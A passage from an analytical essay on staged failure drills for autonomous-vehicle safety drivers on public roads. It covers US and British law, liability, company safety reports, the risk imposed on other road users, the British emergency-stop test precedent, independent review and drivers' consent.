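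Texas regulates testing more lightly. A 2017 law lets automated vehicles use public roads if they can comply with traffic law and meet requirements such as insurance and data recording. In 2025 the state added an authorisation scheme for commercial vehicles that operate with no human driver. Neither law specifically addresses failure drills, and the second is aimed at vehicles without safety drivers.

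In Great Britain, a company can run a trial under existing law if a driver or operator is ready to take control and the vehicle is roadworthy and insured. Under the government's code of practice for trials, companies should train safety drivers to handle hazardous situations and to take back control. BSI gives more detail in two documents, PAS 1881, which specifies what a safety case should cover, and PAS 1884, a guide to safety operators. The code and the BSI documents are not law, so they could not make a road drill illegal.

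General traffic law might apply to deliberate failure drills on public roads. In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere intentionally with a motor vehicle, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The offence fits someone who tampers with a stranger's brakes better than it fits a trainer working for the car's owner. The trainer would claim to have had both authority and reasonable cause, and a court would have to decide whether safety training is a reasonable cause when a test track was available.

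| | Position on road drills | Who is treated as the driver while the ADS is engaged |
|---|---|---|
| US industry guidance | Rules out fault-injection evaluations, but is voluntary | Does not settle legal responsibility |
| California | Not mentioned; permit conditions and traffic law apply | The person in the driver's seat |
| Texas | Not mentioned; traffic law applies | The owner of the ADS, for traffic offences |
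| Great Britain | No specific legal ban; general traffic law applies | The safety driver |

### Who would be liable for a crash

An injured person would normally sue the company. Employers are generally liable for the negligence of employees at work, so it would make little difference whether the safety driver or the trainer made the mistake. The company could also be negligent in its own right for choosing to run the drill. The Consortium's sentence is voluntary guidance, but lawyers can use industry guidance as evidence of what a careful company would do, and a company that did what its own industry said never to do would struggle to show that it had been careful.

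Responsibility for traffic offences is less predictable. In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator while the system is engaged. The owner is therefore responsible if a staged fault takes the car over the lane line before the driver reacts, but the driver is probably responsible if they take over and swerve into the next lane, even though the same drill caused both offences. In California and Great Britain, the person behind the wheel can be held responsible throughout the drill.

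The Tempe crash shows that criminal blame can fall on the driver alone. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, and the company faced no criminal case over the supervision failures that the NTSB found. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The company would find it harder to distance itself from a death during a drill, because an employee would have chosen the fault, the road and the moment. Criminal recklessness in US law usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The company's risk assessment would prove that it knew about the risk, although a thorough assessment might also help show that it had good reason to think the risk justified. A company that skipped the assessment would lose that defence, and prosecutors could still argue that the danger of a steering fault in traffic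 is obvious.

US federal rules require companies to report certain crashes in which an ADS was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. These would usually include a crash during a drill, so a company could not easily hide one. But the public might not learn from the report that the company had caused the failure on purpose.

### What companies disclose

Of the company reports discussed here, Torc's *Innovating Safety and Efficiency* (2021) refers most plainly to failure training for drivers. Torc, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, lists "simulated ADS failure" among the in-vehicle exercises in its training programme. The programme has classroom, closed-course and public-road stages, and Torc doesn't specify where the simulated failures take place. A closed course seems more likely, because Torc certifies some drivers to supervise the ADS only on closed courses and others on all approved roads.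 Torc also requires a second person, the safety conductor, whenever the ADS is engaged. The conductor monitors the driver's performance and can stop a test, which would be useful in a drill.

Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026) describes how the Hyundai-backed robotaxi developer uses closed courses to train safety drivers and to test dangerous or rare situations without risk to the public. Drivers also get classroom teaching, mentoring in the vehicle and refreshers, but the assessment does not mention failure drills for them. Motional offers supervised rides to the public on the Las Vegas Strip, so a drill during that service could also put paying passengers at risk.

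The truck developer Aurora's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022) describes a "Vehicle Controllability Clinic" that new drivers had to pass, meant to improve their reactions and give them more time to respond to traffic. It is unclear from the description whether the clinic included staged failures. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes classroom and closed-course training with periodic refreshers, but does not mention failure drills. By then Aurora was running some trips with only one person on board, so those trips had no second crew member who could stop a drill.

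Companies may still run drills that these reports don't mention. They write the reports voluntarily, around twelve safety topics suggested by the US road-safety regulator, such as cybersecurity and crashworthiness. None of the twelve is devoted to safety drivers, so even a company that ran drills regularly would have no obvious place to report them. Motional also warns that its practices may change after publication.

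Much of the press coverage of robotaxi safety monitors in 2025 and 2026 concerns Tesla, which began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. The coverage has focused on how often these monitors step in and how soon Tesla can do without them, not on how they practise. Someone in the passenger seat cannot steer the car back when it drifts, so a steering drill would test little except whether they could stop the car.

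Companies inject faults on public roads to test their software. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022) describes tests that began on Texas highways that June, after trials in simulation and on closed tracks. One of the two crew members in the truck cuts off data from a sensor, such as the front lidar (laser scanner). The ADS detects the loss, judges how serious it is, then turns on the hazard lights, slows down and looks for a shoulder wide enough to stop on. Afterwards, a crew member manually drives the truck back into traffic.

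Aurora reported dozens of these tests a day. Two dozen a day, five days a week, would be more than 6,000 a year. They are software tests rather than failure drills, because at least one crew member knows about the fault and the truck is designed to remain in control without the missing sensor.

Taken literally, the Consortium's sentence would also forbid Aurora's tests. Aurora is active in the Consortium's work, so it presumably reads the ban as applying only to driver evaluations. That reading makes sense given where the sentence appears, but the Consortium could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

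Other developers test failures away from traffic. Nuro (2025) describes a closed course in Las Vegas where it checks how its system recovers from failures and recreates situations that are too rare or dangerous to capture on public roads. These tests evaluate the software rather than the driver, but they show that at least some companies already have the facilities for driver drills away from public roads.

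### The objection on behalf of other road users

A cyclist riding near a drill faces a risk she did not accept. Her lack of consent does not by itself make the drill wrong, because every driver imposes some risk on strangers without asking them. The objection is stronger here because the testing company, though it does not want anyone hurt, deliberately made the car fail near her when it could have used a test track. If the car hits her, the company cannot call the failure an unfortunate by-product of testing.

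Testing already exposes her to failures, as defenders of drills can point out, but drills could add many more. In the earlier example, with one real failure per 500 hours and one drill per 20 hours, the fleet has 25 staged failures for every real one. Most would be milder than a real failure, but the addition would not be small. The justification for testing also doesn't automatically extend to drills, since a careful drill avoids the real traffic that developers go to public roads to find.

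A better reply is that drills may lower her total risk, because a more alert driver is less likely to miss a real failure that would hurt her. If the drills made everyone they exposed safer, little of the objection would remain. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a similar test, under which it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

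A programme can reduce harm overall and still fail Hansson's test, because the people who bear the risk of the drills may not be the ones who benefit. In the same example, drills prevent 0.0001 missed failures per hour and, if *b*·*s* is 0.01, missed drills cause a quarter as much harm, 0.000025 per hour. But trigger rules keep drills to quiet, straight roads. If those roads account for a tenth of the fleet's hours, the harm from missed drills there is 0.00025 per hour, while the benefit is still 0.0001. A person who meets the cars only on those roads is therefore worse off.

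The imbalance may be worse than this, since real failures are probably rarer on easy roads, so an alert driver has less to prevent there. But few people use these roads, which is why the company chose them, and someone who meets the cars all over the city would still gain. The company could spread the drills over more roads, but the additional roads would usually be busier or harder to drive, so making the programme fairer might also make it more dangerous.

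This reply also assumes a benefit that nobody has demonstrated on the road. The first people exposed to drills would in effect be part of an experiment to test whether that benefit exists. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they need to test emergency treatments on patients who are too ill to consent. Since 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed such tests under strict conditions. The patients themselves must stand to benefit, and researchers must consult and inform the community beforehand. These rules don't apply to driver training, but they require more than a claim that the public will benefit on average.

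Defenders can also point out that learners practise on public roads, where they endanger people who never agreed to it. Society accepts this partly because learners cannot become competent in traffic without driving in it. Nearly every driver was once a learner, so most people who bear the risk have also benefited from the arrangement. In many countries, learners' cars carry plates that warn others to keep their distance. Safety drivers also need practice in traffic, but they get it during ordinary supervised shifts. The learner comparison justifies those shifts much better than it justifies making the car fail, since instructors don't disconnect the brakes to test how a learner reacts.

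### The emergency stop in the British driving test

In some driving tests in Great Britain, the examiner stages an emergency on a public road by asking the candidate to stop the car as quickly and safely as possible, as though a child had run into the road. This is probably the best precedent for a road drill, because it happens around other road users who have no say in it.

The examiner first asks the candidate to pull over, explains that an emergency stop may follow shortly, describes the signal, and promises to look behind before giving it. Once the road behind is clear, the examiner raises a hand and says "Stop!" Afterwards, the examiner tells the candidate that the exercise will not happen again during the test. The candidate therefore knows roughly what will happen, but not exactly when.

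Driving examiners still routinely stage emergencies on public roads, though less often than before. Since 24 November 2025, they have included the emergency stop in one test in seven, down from one in three. The change came with others that gave examiners more flexibility to spend time on faster roads. Great Britain has about 1.8 million car driving tests a year, so the new rate means roughly 260,000 emergency stops instead of 600,000.

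This number makes the precedent look stronger than it is. During the emergency stop, the car works normally and the candidate is already driving it. If the candidate fails to react, the car continues down the road, so the exercise, unlike a steering drill, needs no backstop. The stop is also over before the next car has much time to approach from behind, though the examiner's glance cannot rule out a collision.

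A company could copy the exercise almost exactly. The second crew member would check the road behind and call out "stop", and the safety driver would brake hard out of autonomous mode. That would be a manual takeover rather than a failure drill, and it would not teach the driver to notice that the ADS had missed an obstacle. A physical drill adds a fault and the driver's uncertainty about whether one is coming, and the emergency stop is not a precedent for either.

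The test also has a kind of public approval that a company drill would lack. A government agency designs it, Parliament can hold ministers to account for it, and the examiner has no commercial interest in the candidate's performance. A company that trains its own staff on public roads cannot claim that approval just because its drill resembles the test.

### Notice and independent review

Notifying other road users about the drills would help, but it would not amount to getting their consent. A sign on the car could warn other drivers to leave more room, and a public list of drill routes would let some people avoid them, though people who live on those routes could not. Precise notice would also let the safety driver anticipate the drill.

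A company could avoid this by announcing the programme and its general area beforehand, then publishing the details afterwards. The details should include the number of drills, how many the driver missed, and every occasion when the backstop failed or a driver behind had to brake hard. In Britain, the code of practice asks companies to publish a shortened version of their safety case before a trial, which would be a natural place to announce drills. Omitting the drills would mislead residents about what the cars were doing on their streets.

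Review by the company's own managers is not enough, because they benefit from the testing while strangers bear part of the risk. Motional's Safety Review Board can accept or reject the risks that remain after precautions, but Motional says the board's members are leaders from across the company. Aurora has an external advisory board of transport-safety veterans that meets monthly, and in 2024 Aurora paid the German inspection company TÜV SÜD to audit its safety management. Either could expose a weak drill programme, but the board can only advise, and an audit of safety management doesn't establish whether a particular risk to the public is fair.

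An independent reviewer would need the power to refuse a proposed drill. In California, the obvious choice is the department that issues testing permits, since it can already suspend them. It should first ask for evidence that closed-course drills are not good enough, then for the engineering tests and stopping rules the company would rely on. It should also ask who uses the proposed roads, which the company's engineers may never have considered.

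Other regulators could start by finding out whether companies run these drills at all. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium encourages states to request a summary of safety drivers' training and to use its guidance to prepare questions for companies. A state could ask a company, in a single letter, whether it ever causes failures on public roads to train or test its drivers. The answer would show more than a close reading of the companies' safety reports can.

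### The safety driver's own consent

A company can get consent from its safety drivers more easily than from passing cyclists. Telling a driver about a particular drill beforehand would ruin the surprise, but the driver can agree in advance to a programme that includes unannounced drills. The agreement should cover the kinds of fault, how often they might occur and what the company will do with the results. An employment contract that mentions only "other training as required" would not tell a driver that the company might deliberately make the steering fail.

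Even informed consent means less if a driver could lose their job for refusing. Safety drivers who already fear dismissal after accidents, like those Chu and colleagues interviewed, may not feel free to refuse. A company could make refusal a real option by offering the same training on a closed course, with no loss of pay or shifts. If many drivers then refused the road version, their refusals would be informative, because they understand the cars better than most of the people who might approve the drills.

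Drivers also need to know how the company will use their scores. They will accept the results more easily if poor scores lead to more training rather than dismissal, and drivers who fear dismissal have a reason to hide their mistakes. A company may still have to remove a driver from road testing after repeated slow reactions, but it should set that rule before the first drill. Covert testing already increases stress and damages trust, and a hidden scoring system would make both problems worse.

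Legal risk is the hardest thing to ask a driver to accept. A company can promise to pay a driver's legal costs and any damages, but the driver would have to serve any criminal sentence. In California or Great Britain, a driver who missed a staged fault could face prosecution over a failure that the employer had arranged. The driver's consent to the drill does not remove that risk, and it does not bind other road users.
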